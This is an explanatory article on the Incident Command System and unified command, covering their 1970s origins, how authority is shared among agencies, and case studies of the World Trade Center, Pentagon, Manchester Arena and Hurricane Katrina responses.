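# Incident command and unified command in emergencies shared by many organizations

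## How the Incident Command System and unified command work

The Incident Command System (ICS) is a standard organization for running an emergency response, with fixed roles, common terms and one written plan for each work period. Fire agencies in southern California developed it in the 1970s, and public bodies across the United States now use it for wildfires, chemical spills, searches and parades. Unified command is the form ICS takes when several organizations have authority over the same incident. Their commanders jointly set objectives and issue one plan, while each organization keeps its legal authority. Both arrangements exist because, when an emergency is too big for one organization to handle, someone has to make decisions that people from other organizations will accept.

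### The 1970 fires and the system that followed

From 22 September to 4 October 1970, hot, dry winds drove 17 major wildfires across half a million acres of southern California. The fires killed 16 people and destroyed nearly 700 structures. In *FIRESCOPE*, a Forest Service report on the research prompted by the fires, Chase (1980) judged that the federal, state, county and local fire services had cooperated well. But no single office had current information on all the fires, so nobody could plan for the whole region or weigh requests for engines from different fires against each other. Crews from different agencies struggled to reach one another because radio channels were crowded and there were many separate frequencies. The agencies also had different terms, procedures and organization charts, which caused confusion when they worked together.

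Later accounts add to the list. *History of ICS* (1994), part of a national training curriculum, includes unclear lines of authority, too many people reporting to one supervisor, and no structure for joint planning. *Incident Command System (ICS)*, the U.S. Forest Service's overview for the public, calls unclear or unspecified objectives probably the worst problem. Chase had put missing information first, but the Forest Service's later diagnosis fits the finished system better, since most of ICS is for writing down one set of objectives and passing it to the people who do the work.

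A House subcommittee originally recommended $900,000 for research at two sites, and it wanted the one in Riverside, California, to concentrate on detecting and mapping fires from the air. The researchers and fire agencies who studied the problem concluded that the agencies also needed a shared way to plan with this information. The program they set up in 1972 was named FIRESCOPE (Firefighting Resources of Southern California Organized for Potential Emergencies). Its seven partners were the Forest Service, the California Department of Forestry, the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the fire departments of Los Angeles City and of Los Angeles, Santa Barbara and Ventura counties.

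The seven partners never fully agreed, and Chase admitted that consensus "remained an elusive goal". They accepted the basic concepts but kept disputing details such as the radio network and the data-processing standards, so the researchers finished the design using their own best judgment. Adoption took most of a decade. FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System* dates the agreement on common terms and procedures to 1976, the use of parts of ICS on several wildfires to 1978, and formal adoption by the state's forestry and emergency agencies to 1980. A 1974 economic forecast, made before the system was built, put the possible savings at more than 15 percent of yearly protection costs and fire losses. Researchers still argue about how well ICS performs outside the fire service.

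ICS then spread through the fire service and through regulation. In 1981 the National Wildfire Coordinating Group, which brings federal and state fire agencies together, accepted a recommendation to develop ICS for the whole country. By 1994, according to *History of ICS*, the federal workplace safety agency required every public or private organization that handled hazardous materials to use ICS, and the Coast Guard was building it into the response to oil spills.

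ICS was already widespread before the September 11 attacks, which led the federal government to make it a national standard. A 2003 presidential directive ordered the creation of a National Incident Management System (NIMS), which uses ICS to run the scene of an incident. The Department of Homeland Security issued the first version on 1 March 2004, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *National Incident Management System* (2008) describes it as a "consistent nationwide template" for governments, charities and firms. Grant conditions also encouraged adoption. From fiscal year 2005, federal departments had to make adopting NIMS a requirement for their preparedness grants, as far as the law allowed, according to the *Unified Command Technical Assistance Document* (2007) from the National Response Team, the group of 16 federal agencies that plans for oil and chemical spills.

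The standard is still in force. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026) cites both a statute and the directive as requiring the department to use NIMS. In May 2026 a council reviewing FEMA's future recommended changes to the agency, but it would keep NIMS standards, according to the National Special Districts Association's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026).

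### The commander and the staff

An incident commander has delegated authority to set objectives and direct everyone assigned to an incident. The commander also ranks priorities, builds the organization, approves the plan and decides what information the press may have.

An incident commander's power comes from a delegation of authority, a written grant in which the head of an organization sets out what the commander may decide and spend. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Introduction to Unified Command for All-Hazard Incidents* (2018), a course manual for fire officers, teaches that a commander needs this document signed before taking any responsibility for an incident. A chief may rely on an implied grant in his or her own district, but not when sent to help a neighboring county. The agency head who signs the grant keeps control of policy and leaves tactics to the commander.

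Three officers work directly for the commander. The information officer deals with the press and the public. The liaison officer deals with organizations that are helping but have no share in command. The safety officer looks for hazards and may stop an unsafe act on the spot. Below them come four sections, each under a chief:

- **Operations** does the work that ends the emergency. Most people at an incident belong to it, and its chief directs all tactics.
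- **Planning** collects information, keeps track of every crew and vehicle, and assembles the written plan.
- **Logistics** supplies food, fuel, radios, buildings and medical care for the responders.
- **Finance and administration** records hours, contracts, claims and costs.

On a small fire, one person may do all of this. Sections open when the commander can no longer cover a function alone, and they close as the incident shrinks. Chase thought it essential that agencies use ICS on small, everyday incidents too, because otherwise crews would have to learn two systems and switch between them just as a fire grew dangerous. California took that advice. In *The History of FIRESCOPE in California*, from Cal OES (the current name of the Office of Emergency Services), the state's fire and rescue chief describes firefighters using ICS at an ordinary house fire. But the U.S. Fire Administration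 estimates that fire departments handle 99.7 percent of their incidents with a single alarm, so few officers have much experience running a full staff.

Every responder reports to only one supervisor, a rule called unity of command, so that no crew has to choose between conflicting orders. The number of people or units that one supervisor directs is called the span of control. The U.S. Fire Administration sets a range of three to seven, with five as the best number.

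Using a single command post reduces the number of links agencies need to coordinate. If ten agencies respond to an incident and each has to settle matters directly with every other, there are 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 links, and on any of them a message can go missing or two people can come away with different understandings. If all ten deal with one command post instead, they need only ten links. With twenty agencies, the number falls from 190 to twenty. However, one commander can't supervise ten agencies, which is one reason the liaison officer exists. Agencies that send crews assign them to operations, and agencies that only need to stay informed talk to the liaison officer.

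With a span of control of five, 125 field units, such as fire engines, need 25 supervisors at the first level, five above those and one at the top, for a total of 31 on three levels. FIRESCOPE's designers built the first level into the system by grouping engines into strike teams, typically with five engines under one leader. The five people above the strike team leaders would be division supervisors, and the person at the top would be the operations chief. With a span of three, the same 125 units would need 64 supervisors on five levels. With a span of seven, they would need 22 on three levels. A narrow span gives each supervisor time to watch the work, but it adds levels, and an order from the top can be distorted each time it is passed down a level.

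### The planning cycle

ICS divides an incident into operational periods, often of 12 or 24 hours. One incident action plan covers each period. It is a single document with the objectives and everyone's assignments, and the staff prepare it during the period before. The cycle runs like this:

1. The commander sets objectives for the next period. A usable objective names a result that somebody can check, such as keeping the fire north of a certain road until six in the morning.
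2. The operations chief works out tactics that would reach the objectives, and the crews and equipment those tactics need.
3. The section chiefs meet. They compare what operations needs with what logistics can supply, assign the available crews and decide what to order. If the gap is too wide, the tactics have to change, or the commander has to settle for less.
4. The planning chief assembles the plan, and the commander approves it.
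5. Supervisors receive their assignments at the start of the period, and operations carries the plan out.
6. The planning section records what the crews achieved and where the fire, flood or spill now stands. The commander starts again from there.

The first hours of an emergency are less orderly. A chief who has just arrived gives orders by radio from a plan in his or her head, and the paperwork follows if the incident lasts. Even later, planners cannot foresee every shift of wind over 12 hours, so the written plan sets objectives and assignments, and supervisors decide how to carry them out. This process works poorly when an event changes fundamentally within minutes, because the commander may need new objectives before the staff can finish writing up the old ones.

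### Who can overrule whom

Command, control and coordination have distinct meanings here, though people often use the words loosely. Command is the authority to set objectives and give binding orders. Control is directing people and equipment to carry out those orders and checking that they did. Coordination is sharing information and matching requests with resources among organizations that have no authority over one another. The simplest way to tell command from coordination is to check whether the recipient is free to refuse. A crew leader has a duty to obey a commander's order, but a county may refuse a coordinator's request for engines.

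FIRESCOPE kept command and coordination separate from the start. Alongside ICS, it developed the Multiagency Coordination System, whose center gathered reports on every fire in the region and helped agencies send crews where they were most needed. Chase stressed that this system had no operational authority. NIMS keeps the division. According to FEMA's training lesson *NIMS Command and Coordination Structures*, ICS manages the scene, emergency operations centers support it from elsewhere, and senior officials in a multiagency coordination group give policy guidance and allocate scarce resources. When engines lent by a neighbor under a mutual aid agreement arrive, they come under the control of the commander at the incident, according to FEMA's *Interconnectivity of NIMS Command and Coordination Structures*.

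Organizations that share an emergency have four main arrangements to choose from, and they differ most in who has the last word.

| Arrangement | Who sets the objectives | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|
| Single command | One incident commander, usually from the agency with primary jurisdiction | The commander can overrule everyone assigned to the incident. The agency head who delegated the authority can overrule the commander. |
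| Unified command | The commanders of all organizations with authority over the incident, jointly | Together they can overrule anyone below them. No member can overrule another merely by being a member. |
| Lead agency | The body that a law or plan names as first among those responding, alone or after consulting the others | It depends on the wording. Some lead agencies can direct the others; some can only convene them. |
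| Multiagency coordination | Each incident's own commander | The group ranks incidents and shares out scarce resources. It cannot command crews, and each agency keeps authority over its own. |

Single command is the simplest of these. American Public University's *Establishing Command* describes the commander under it as the one person responsible for strategy, tactics, and ordering and releasing resources. A lead agency can look much the same from outside but be far weaker, because the title alone gives it no power to direct anyone. Its authority depends on the statute or plan behind it.

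A fifth body, area command, ranks incidents and distributes scarce equipment, as a coordination group does. Unlike a coordination group, it can also give orders to incident commanders, because they report to the area commander when several fires draw on the same pool of crews. Area commands are often unified, with a seat for every agency legally responsible for the outcome.

Unified command was a compromise, and *ICS 300*, a U.S. Department of Agriculture course, explains how the designers of ICS arrived at it. Putting one agency's commander over all the others would have been illegal in some cases and politically unwise in others. The designers also considered dividing an incident by area or function so that each agency could run its own part. This was the easiest option politically, but they rejected it on grounds of cost and effectiveness. They were also convinced that there would be chaos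 unless one person directed tactics. They therefore split the commander's job so that several people would choose the objectives together and one person would direct the work.

Unified command was originally looser than it is now. In Chase's 1980 account, each agency kept full command within its own boundaries, through its own commander and subordinates, unless it agreed otherwise, and a joint command post coordinated the agencies. Current courses teach a single operations chief for the whole incident. The agencies' legal position has not changed. Each still holds its own powers, and having a single chief depends on their agreement.

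### A fire that crosses from federal land into a city

The compromise is easiest to judge in a specific case. *Unified Command* (Duprey, 2023) presents a training exercise for fire chiefs from the Forest Service, Los Angeles County and the city of Pasadena. In the exercise, a building fire has spread into the brush by 3:30 on a warm September afternoon, and all three agencies have sent a chief and five engines. Between them they also have eight hand crews, four bulldozers, four helicopters and two air tankers. The fire threatens 20 to 30 homes. The wind is light, but forecasters expect Santa Ana winds, hot gusts that blow from the desert toward the coast, to begin at sunset. If the fire is not contained by then, it will threaten hundreds of homes.

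If the fire instead starts in the national forest and burns into the city, the three agencies face the same problem. The Forest Service cannot command the city's fire department, and the city has no authority over federal land.

An agency that wants to join a unified command should be able to answer yes to three questions from the U.S. Fire Administration: whether the law gives it a role at the incident, whether it has brought crews or equipment and the money to pay for them, and whether it could accept being sued over the outcome. The last question discourages those who want a say without being accountable for the result. The National Response Team has similar requirements and adds that a member must supply someone who can make decisions at any hour and commit the organization's money. It also advises keeping the group as small as possible.

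All three fire agencies qualify for a seat in the unified command. The city police also have authority, over evacuation and road closures, but when several jurisdictions share an incident, each usually sends one responsible official. The city would probably send a single chief, and its police would work inside the operations section. The electric company is important because it owns the power lines in the fire's path and can switch them off, but it has no legal authority over the fire, so it doesn't qualify. It sends someone to the liaison officer instead. Similarly, according to *A Challenge of Unified Command*, an article in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*, railways have a say on technical railway matters at accidents on their tracks but usually have no jurisdiction over the emergency. A neighboring town that lends two engines doesn't get a seat either, and its crews take their orders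 from operations.

Deciding who joins a unified command takes some firmness. Fire Engineering's *Unified Command at Wildfires* recounts an incident at which many people raised their hands for a place in the unified command. It ended up with five members, from the sheriff's office, two state agencies, the federal environmental agency and the first management team on the scene. Everyone else went to the liaison officer, and many of them later worked in the field as technical specialists.

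Before the staff begin to plan, the three chiefs meet alone for a short command meeting to agree on objectives. Each chief first states their agency's priorities and legal limits. The Forest Service chief might say that bulldozers may not enter a protected canyon, and the city chief might say that the council will expect engines in front of houses. From these they draw up a common list of objectives, rank them and choose an overall strategy. Then they agree on an operations chief, how to order equipment, costs and what to tell the public, and they put the important decisions in writing.

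Ranking the objectives is the hard part in this fire, because every engine parked at a threatened house this afternoon is one fewer at the fire's edge, and an uncontained edge at sunset puts hundreds more houses in danger. Duprey suggests one plausible answer, that the Forest Service work on the perimeter while the two municipal departments protect buildings, but he leaves the chiefs free to choose another. Whatever they choose, their objectives might be to move residents out before dark, lose none of the threatened homes, and contain the fire's edge on the city side before the wind arrives. These objectives begin the planning cycle, which runs as it would under one commander, with one plan for all three agencies.

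The three chiefs choose one operations chief because, although they can take half an hour to agree on objectives, they can't jointly decide where a tanker will drop its load in the next two minutes with a hand crew somewhere below it. The operations chief normally comes from the agency with the greatest involvement, is ideally the most experienced person available, and has full authority to carry out the operations part of the plan for all three chiefs. Deputies can come from the other two agencies. If the city chief wants engines moved, he or she asks the other chiefs or the operations chief and does not call the crews.

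One FEMA lesson, *Unified Command*, says the unified command can allocate resources regardless of who owns them. Another FEMA lesson, also titled *Unified Command*, says each partner keeps authority over its own people and equipment. USDA resolves this apparent contradiction by separating kinds of authority. A Pasadena engine at this fire stays under Pasadena's administrative and policy control, so the city still pays the crew and sets its working rules, but the crew answers to the operations chief for its assignment that afternoon.

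Orders for more equipment go through a single ordering point run by one of the three agencies. Without it, the Forest Service and the county might each request the same helicopter, or each assume the other had.

The chiefs also agree at the command meeting how to split the costs, so each needs authority from their own agency to do so. One method USDA suggests is to divide the shared services, with one agency providing food, another fuel and a third security. This avoids three sets of contracts. The chiefs still need an explicit agreement on larger bills, such as those for air tankers, and it is better to reach it early, before anyone knows whose land will burn most.

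The National Response Team insists that unified command is not "decision by committee" and expects members to resolve most disagreements by explaining their reasons to one another. If that fails, the others would normally defer to the member whose agency has primary jurisdiction over the issue. Fire Engineering states the fallback more bluntly, saying that each commander decides matters in his own area without the others' consent.

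If the city chief wants bulldozers to cut a line through the protected canyon, the Forest Service decides, because the canyon is federal land. The city decides whether to order an evacuation, even if the Forest Service thinks it premature, because the streets belong to the city. The rule works here because each issue clearly falls under one agency's authority.

At five o'clock a harder dispute arises. Each air tanker has time for one more flight before the wind arrives, and the city chief wants both over the houses. The Forest Service chief wants both on the fire's edge, to protect more houses later. Neither agency has primary jurisdiction, because the choice affects both sides of the boundary. The operations chief can assign the tankers if the plan ranks one objective above the other. If the chiefs listed both objectives without ranking them, the operations chief has no instruction to follow,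 and either choice will look to one agency like a breach of the agreement.

No one else in the structure can settle the dispute either. The chiefs may have named a spokesperson as the staff's single point of contact, but the U.S. Fire Administration specifies that this person makes no decisions alone. A coordination group could find a third tanker if one is free, but it can't command the two already flying. If the chiefs call their superiors, the disagreement moves to a federal official and a mayor, who have no common boss who could rule in time.

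Unified command does not by itself name one decision-maker. FEMA's *Unified Command*, the agency's lesson for beginners, states that there is "no single 'Commander'" and that the group manages the incident through objectives its members approve jointly. Agencies take part voluntarily, and because each keeps authority over its own people, one that loses patience could in principle withdraw its engines. The National Response Team nevertheless considers the command function to have failed if the members cannot produce clear objectives for the next operational period.

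A way to settle disputes among the chiefs has to be in place before a dispute starts. The chiefs can agree at their first meeting who will decide each kind of question, and how long they will argue before that person decides. Or a legislature can choose who decides, as Congress did for oil spills when it gave a federal official, the Federal On-Scene Coordinator, legal authority to direct the response.

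## Rescue services at the World Trade Center, the Pentagon and Manchester Arena

In July 2001, New York City Mayor Rudolph Giuliani updated a directive under which one city agency would serve as incident commander for each type of emergency and manage the whole response. The Mayor's Office of Emergency Management would coordinate the agencies at the scene and pick the commander if no agency was the obvious choice.

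Two months later, hijackers flew two airliners into the Twin Towers of the World Trade Center. *Heroism and Horror*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, describes the rescue. Everyone understood that the fire department was the lead agency. But the fire and police departments each considered itself operationally independent, and the fire department never managed the city's response as a whole.

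### Separate commands in New York

The first plane struck the North Tower at 8:46 a.m. on September 11. By about 8:50, according to a review of the response by the FDNY, the city's fire department, its first chief on the scene had opened a command post in the tower's lobby. Around 9:00 the department's top chief took overall command from West Street, on the western edge of the site, and left tactics to the chiefs in the lobbies. At the same time, the police department's top chief arrived at Church and Vesey Streets, on the opposite side. The police Emergency Service Unit, which carries out specialized rescues, directed its teams from a post there. Police officers from the Port Authority, the agency that built the complex, gathered in several places before trying to form a command post at West and Vesey Streets.

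The emergency management office should have connected these commands. Its headquarters was on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center, just north of the North Tower, and it had no backup site. A senior official ordered everyone out at about 9:30, before any liaisons from other agencies had arrived.

Cooperation between police and firefighters varied from one lobby to the next. At about 9:15, the first police rescue team to enter the North Tower tried to check in with the fire chiefs, who rebuffed it, and staff from the emergency management office did not intervene. In the South Tower lobby, an official from the same office had no command over either department but made sure that the police team reported to the fire chief. They agreed that the officers would climb in support of the firefighters. Another police team later entered the North Tower on a different level and did not try to check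 in.

The chiefs also lacked information that the police had. Police helicopters circled the towers all morning, but the chiefs in the North Tower got no reports from them. One chief said later that people watching television knew more about the upper floors than he did. The fire department's main communications van could pick up the helicopters' channel, but it was out for repairs, and the backup van could not pick up the channel.

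### The 29 minutes between the collapses

The South Tower fell at 9:59 and the North Tower at 10:28. In between, the three services had very different information.

| | Fire department | City police | Port Authority police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command posts | The posts on West Street and in the North Tower lobby stopped working. Senior chiefs sheltered in a garage for about ten minutes. | The rescue unit's post at Church and Vesey could still give orders. | The post at West and Vesey had to move north. |
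| News of the collapse | A fireboat reported it at once by radio, but nobody was left at the command posts to hear. The top chief confirmed it at about 10:15. | A helicopter crew reported it at once. | Some officers in the North Tower learned of the danger only from other rescuers. |
| Order to leave the North Tower | A lobby chief gave it within a minute, without knowing that the South Tower had fallen. The top chief repeated it at about 10:15. | The rescue unit's commander gave it by 10:00 and said why. | Most officers in the tower could not receive the channel that carried it. |

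The helicopter crews also gave the police two warnings about the North Tower, but the fire chiefs heard neither. At 10:04 the crews reported that the tower's top 15 stories were glowing red and might collapse, and at 10:08 a pilot said he did not think the tower would last much longer.

The police order to evacuate explained that the other tower had collapsed, and that explanation mattered. A police team on the 31st floor found the news so hard to believe that they asked their commander to repeat it, and then started down. Many firefighters heard only that they should evacuate. Some stopped to help people who could not walk or waited for missing members of their company, and others sat and rested. Several surviving firefighters thought they and their colleagues would have hurried if they had known about the collapse.

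On its way down, the police team told firefighters to leave. One of the officers believed that some firefighters refused to take orders from police, and at least one firefighter has said that he refused. Another remembers officers running past without a word. Under unity of command, firefighters did not answer to the police. The police needed to get the warning to a fire chief, who could turn it into an order, but the two departments had no joint command post where they could do that.

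A joint post might not have saved many of the 343 firefighters who died, and the 9/11 Commission had good reasons for declining to estimate how many. Before the first tower fell, no helicopter pilot predicted that either would. The fire department learned of that collapse from its own boat as early as the police learned of it from the air. At most 32 of the companies that dispatchers had sent to the North Tower were inside it, and at least 24 of those received the instruction to leave.

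Much of the trouble at the World Trade Center was within the fire department. Off-duty firefighters came without being called, some without radios, and more companies arrived than the chiefs had requested. By 9:30 many units had gathered on West Street and in an undamaged hotel between the towers, while the chief in the South Tower desperately needed more. The department did not know where those companies were, so a joint command could not have moved them either.

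The Commission went further and judged that poor coordination had not harmed the evacuation of civilians. That is hard to reconcile with its own account of the emergency calls. Fire chiefs had ordered both towers emptied by 8:57, but nobody told the 911 operators, who worked for the police, or the fire department's dispatchers. For the next hour, operators and dispatchers often advised callers to stay where they were. They also did not know that the police had ruled out rescues from the roof. In the South Tower, one stairwell was passable at first, and at least four people used it to escape from the 81st floor or above. The Commission accepts that the missing information may have harmed others who called from the upper floors. Its judgment fits people below the points of impact much better, since they made up only 110 of the 2,052 dead whose workplaces it could identify.

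At a hearing in 2004, Commissioner John Lehman called it a scandal that nobody in New York had a clear line of authority, CBS News reported. Thomas Von Essen, who had been fire commissioner during the attack, objected that it was not a tabletop drill. Von Essen was right that a clearer chain of command would not have made the radios work 50 floors up. But Lehman was complaining about arrangements that the city could have made before the attack. The consultants McKinsey similarly advised the fire department to bring all its procedures into line with ICS and to train everyone likely to respond, according to Fire Engineering's *Excerpted recommendations from the McKinsey report*.

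In May 2004 the city adopted a plan that allowed several agencies to lead jointly after a terrorist attack. The Commission thought the plan fell short because it did not require the agencies to run every unit from one overall command post.

### Who commanded at the Pentagon

At 9:37 the same morning, a third airliner hit the Pentagon, across the Potomac River from Washington, killing 125 people in the building and all 64 aboard. Several organizations could claim to lead the response. The Pentagon was a military building under the control of the secretary of defense. Because the crash was a terrorist attack, the Justice Department was the lead federal agency, and it had delegated operations to the FBI. Arlington County, Virginia, where the Pentagon stands, was responsible for the fire and the injured.

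The county's fire department established command at 9:41 and served as incident commander because the immediate problem was a plane crash, a fire and a partly collapsed building. The FBI had the title of lead agency, but this did not put it in charge of the firefighters, and the military did not command the rescue even though it owned the building. The fire department of Fort Myer, a nearby army post, came to help, as did soldiers from the Military District of Washington, state police, airport firefighters and FEMA.

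Two evacuations suggest how well this worked. At 9:55 the incident commander saw that part of the building was about to fall and ordered everyone away from it. It fell two minutes later and injured no rescuers. At 10:15 the FBI warned that another hijacked plane was approaching, and the commander cleared the command post. The second evacuation is better evidence of cooperation because the commander could see the damaged wall himself but needed an agency from another level of government to tell him about the plane.

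The 9/11 Commission credited the result to trust among the responders, the use of ICS and a regional approach. Many of the fire and police agencies had worked together at big events and in exercises, and that month they were preparing for the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Washington. Firehouse's *9/11 Report Cites Need For Unified Command* notes that the region's departments used ICS almost every day, whenever they helped one another with major fires and accidents. Chase had thought such everyday use essential. When the county reviewed its own performance, it put these links with its neighbors first among its strengths, according to Connection Newspapers' *County Takes Final Look At Sept. 11 Efforts*.

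Communications at the Pentagon were nearly as bad as in New York. In its after-action report, Arlington County (2003) called almost every aspect of communications problematic. Cell phones were of little use and the radio channels were jammed. Herald-Standard's *Report lauds response to Pentagon, calls for better communication* quotes the county's finding that in the first few hours, messengers on foot were at times the most reliable way to pass on an order. Units also arrived without asking the commander, as they had in New York.

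Jammed radios alone cannot explain what went wrong at the World Trade Center. Radios also jammed at the Pentagon, but this did much less harm because a messenger could walk to the crews, whereas in New York one engine company had climbed to the 54th floor.

### Gold, silver and bronze in Manchester

In a large incident in Britain, the police, ambulance and fire services each have commanders at three levels, none of whom can give orders to another service. The strategic, or gold, commander sets the aims and usually works from headquarters. The tactical, or silver, commander turns those aims into a plan, and the operational, or bronze, commander directs crews at the scene.

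The Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP) are supposed to keep these separate chains of command working together. Commanders should meet in one place, communicate clearly, coordinate their work, assess the risks together and build a shared understanding of the situation. Unlike unified command, JESIP provides no single operations chief, and no service has to accept another's risk assessment.

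At 22:31 on 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, the foyer of Manchester Arena, as a concert was ending. The Arena adjoins a railway station, so both Greater Manchester Police and British Transport Police responded. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by Sir John Saunders, found that the response started well. Unarmed officers from both forces were soon treating the injured as best they could. Armed officers were inside the Arena by 22:43. They established that there was no gunman in the City Room and guarded its entrances. It should then have been possible to bring in medical help quickly.

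Only one paramedic worked in the City Room until two more joined him at 23:15, 44 minutes after the explosion. No other paramedics went in. Police, Arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables. The fire service had suitable stretchers and people trained to use them, but its crews were not at the Arena.

### Why the firefighters were two hours late

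Most of the times below come from the Inquiry's chronology. The two marked with an asterisk are calculated from intervals that the Inquiry's lawyer, Paul Greaney, gave in ITV News' *Arena inquiry* (2021).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:31 | The bomb explodes. |
| 22:34* | The fire service's control room learns of an explosion. |
| 22:40* | The fire service's duty liaison officer, Andy Berry, gets the first alert. |
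| 22:58 | The first ambulance reaches the site. |
| 23:39 | Rescuers carry the last living casualty out of the City Room. |
| 23:40 | Berry reaches Philips Park fire station, the crews' meeting point. |
| 00:02 | The first fire engine reaches Manchester Central fire station. |
| 00:36 | The first fire engine reaches the Arena site. |
| 00:49 | Firefighters enter the railway station. |

Accounts of the delay differ slightly because they measure different things. The first fire engine arrived two hours and five minutes after the bomb, or two hours and six minutes according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Manchester Arena inquiry examines emergency response to suicide bombing* (2021). Firefighters entered the station 13 minutes later. The fire service took six minutes on average to reach a scene. At that pace an engine would have arrived at about 22:40, so the crews were just under two hours late.

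Berry's job was to advise his own commanders and deal with the other services. A police inspector at the scene proposed meeting in the car park of Manchester Cathedral, near the Arena, but Berry rejected this and sent the crews to Philips Park, three miles away, according to The Independent's *Mobilising miles from scene ‘led to fire crews arriving two hours later’*. While driving there, he repeatedly tried and failed to reach the police force duty officer, the inspector who had initial command for Greater Manchester Police. His satellite navigation took him down winding country roads, The Independent reported, and he agreed at the hearing that he had not really known where he was. By the time he arrived, the people his crews could have carried were already out of the City Room.

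The ambulance service also gathered at a fire station, but one much closer to the Arena. Six ambulances left Manchester Central fire station at 23:06, and the first arrived two minutes later.

*Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* (Jacques, 2022) lists among the Inquiry's findings that nobody had set a single meeting place for everyone and that the control rooms had no shared radio channel. The control rooms phoned one another instead, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. At 23:54 Berry asked the police where their forward command post was, and they named yet another car park. Police staff did not try a joint channel to find out who was listening until 23:58, when the fire control room answered. British Transport Police appointed a bronze commander at 23:12, but he did not reach the site until 01:23.

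The force duty officer had also declared Operation Plato, Britain's plan for an attack by terrorists moving around with guns. Under Plato the police divide the area into hot, warm and cold zones, and rescuers' training determines which zones they may work in. The duty officer did not tell the ambulance or fire services about the declaration.

Some commanders did meet at police headquarters. The ambulance service's tactical commander, Annemarie Rooney, arrived there at 23:12. Three minutes later her police counterpart told her that the attacker was a suicide bomber and that this was not a shooting, but nobody told her about Plato until 00:18. The fire service had no one with them until 00:05, and its liaison officer learned of Plato at 00:15. In the same minute, the fire service's incident commander asked his control room whether the police had declared Plato, and its staff wrongly said no.

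Sharing a room therefore helped but was not enough. Rooney learned the most useful fact within minutes of arriving, while the firefighters had nobody there to hear it. Yet she waited more than an hour to learn of a declaration that affected where her crews could work.

The people who knew most about the danger were in the City Room. The police bronze commander, the armed officers and the only paramedic there all thought the room was safe enough for rescuers without special protection. The Inquiry found that no one in any service had asked the bronze commander for his opinion.

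Saunders did not think the firefighters lacked courage, and many were angry and ashamed that they had missed the rescue. He found that some commanders had been cautious because they feared for the lives of the people they would send in. He was harder on the senior officers, almost all of whom told him that checking their subordinates' work was not their job. A simple check might have caught the mistakes of the few people on whom the response depended. Most members of the other services had not noticed that the firefighters were missing.

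John Atkinson, one of the 22 who died, left the City Room on a makeshift stretcher 46 minutes after the explosion and reached a hospital 95 minutes after it. The Inquiry concluded that he would probably have survived if the response had been better. It found a remote possibility that Saffie-Rose Roussos could have survived, and no possibility for the others. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service has apologized, and its chief called the response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective" in the *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*.

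JESIP had also broken down in earlier emergencies, and at one point in the hearings Saunders suggested abandoning it. The witnesses all defended it and he came to agree with them, but he wanted changes. Among other things, he asked the national bodies to consider a rule that commanders follow the critical decisions of whichever commander is most directly concerned, unless they have a good reason not to. This rule would bring JESIP closer to the way members of a unified command settle disagreements. He also wanted guidance on where commanders should stand, and a hotline to the force duty officer whenever the police declare Plato.

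### How far the comparison goes

The difference in rescuers' deaths between New York and the Pentagon should not be credited entirely to ICS, and it would be wrong even to guess at its share. The same attackers struck both sites on the same morning, and ICS was firmly in place only at the Pentagon, but the Pentagon was also a far easier emergency. Its commander had one low, damaged building that was simple to seal off. New York had two burning towers of 110 stories, with between 16,400 and 18,800 civilians in the complex when the first plane hit. The 9/11 Commission warned that the two experiences were not comparable.

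Comparisons within a single site are more reliable, since everyone there faced the same emergency. In the South Tower an official introduced the police to the fire chief and they worked together, while in the North Tower nobody made that introduction. In Manchester the ambulance service sent vehicles to the scene and a commander to police headquarters, and it got staff to the injured, though far too few. The fire service did neither in time. Both comparisons are small, and other things differed too, but they support getting someone with authority into the same place as the other services early.

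Responders at Manchester did not follow JESIP, so the case is poor evidence of whether it works when followed and better evidence of whether people will follow it. Many of the ordinary responders that night knew little or nothing of the plans, and earlier exercises had exposed similar faults that nobody had fixed. New York's directive had been in force for two months when the fire chiefs turned the police team away. Both cities had formal arrangements that responders were not in the habit of using. Arlington had both the formal structure and years of practice with its neighbors, so these cases cannot show how well the structure or the practice would have worked alone.

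## Naming a lead agency: Hurricane Katrina and Britain's Covid-19 planning

New York's directive of July 2001 at least called for one incident commander in each type of emergency. The National Response Plan, which the US Department of Homeland Security released in January 2005, did not settle who would be in command. Under the plan, the department's secretary could name a Principal Federal Official as the lead federal official in a disaster, but that official had no authority to direct any other federal or state official.

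Hurricane Katrina hit Louisiana on 29 August 2005, less than eight months later. It killed at least 1,330 people, and levee failures flooded about 80 percent of New Orleans. The House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the White House's *Lessons Learned* report and a Senate committee's chapter on the plan, *Failures in National Response Plan*, all describe confusion about who led the federal response, but they differ on who was at fault.

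### Who could give orders to whom

The Stafford Act, an older law, requires the president to appoint a Federal Coordinating Officer after declaring a disaster. Until 2005 this officer led the federal response in the disaster area. The new plan kept the post and added the Principal Federal Official without clearly dividing the work between them.

| Position | Holder during Katrina | Could direct | Could not direct |
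|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Coordinating Officer, one per state | William Lokey in Louisiana, Bill Carwile in Mississippi | Federal agencies in that state, under power delegated from the president. Only this officer could commit federal disaster money. | The governor, state agencies or the state's National Guard |
| Principal Federal Official | Michael Brown, then Vice Admiral Thad Allen | Nobody, on the strength of the title alone | The coordinating officers, or any other federal or state official |
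| Governor | Kathleen Blanco in Louisiana, Haley Barbour in Mississippi | State agencies and the National Guard | Federal agencies and active-duty troops |
| Commander of Joint Task Force Katrina | Lieutenant General Russel Honoré | Active-duty troops | National Guard troops serving under a governor |

Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, made Brown the Principal Federal Official on the evening after landfall. Chertoff later told Congress that Brown was his "battlefield commander". The Select Committee replied that the Federal Coordinating Officer had the legal authority to command the response.

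Brown had some power over the coordinating officers because they worked for him in his other job, as director of FEMA. The White House thought this made up for the weakness of his new title. The Senate committee thought he should never have held both jobs, since the plan required a Principal Federal Official to give up all normal duties. Brown had also missed the training that the plan required. Both criticisms of the appointment are fair, but if Brown had handed FEMA's work to someone else, as the plan required, he would have lost his authority over the coordinating officers.

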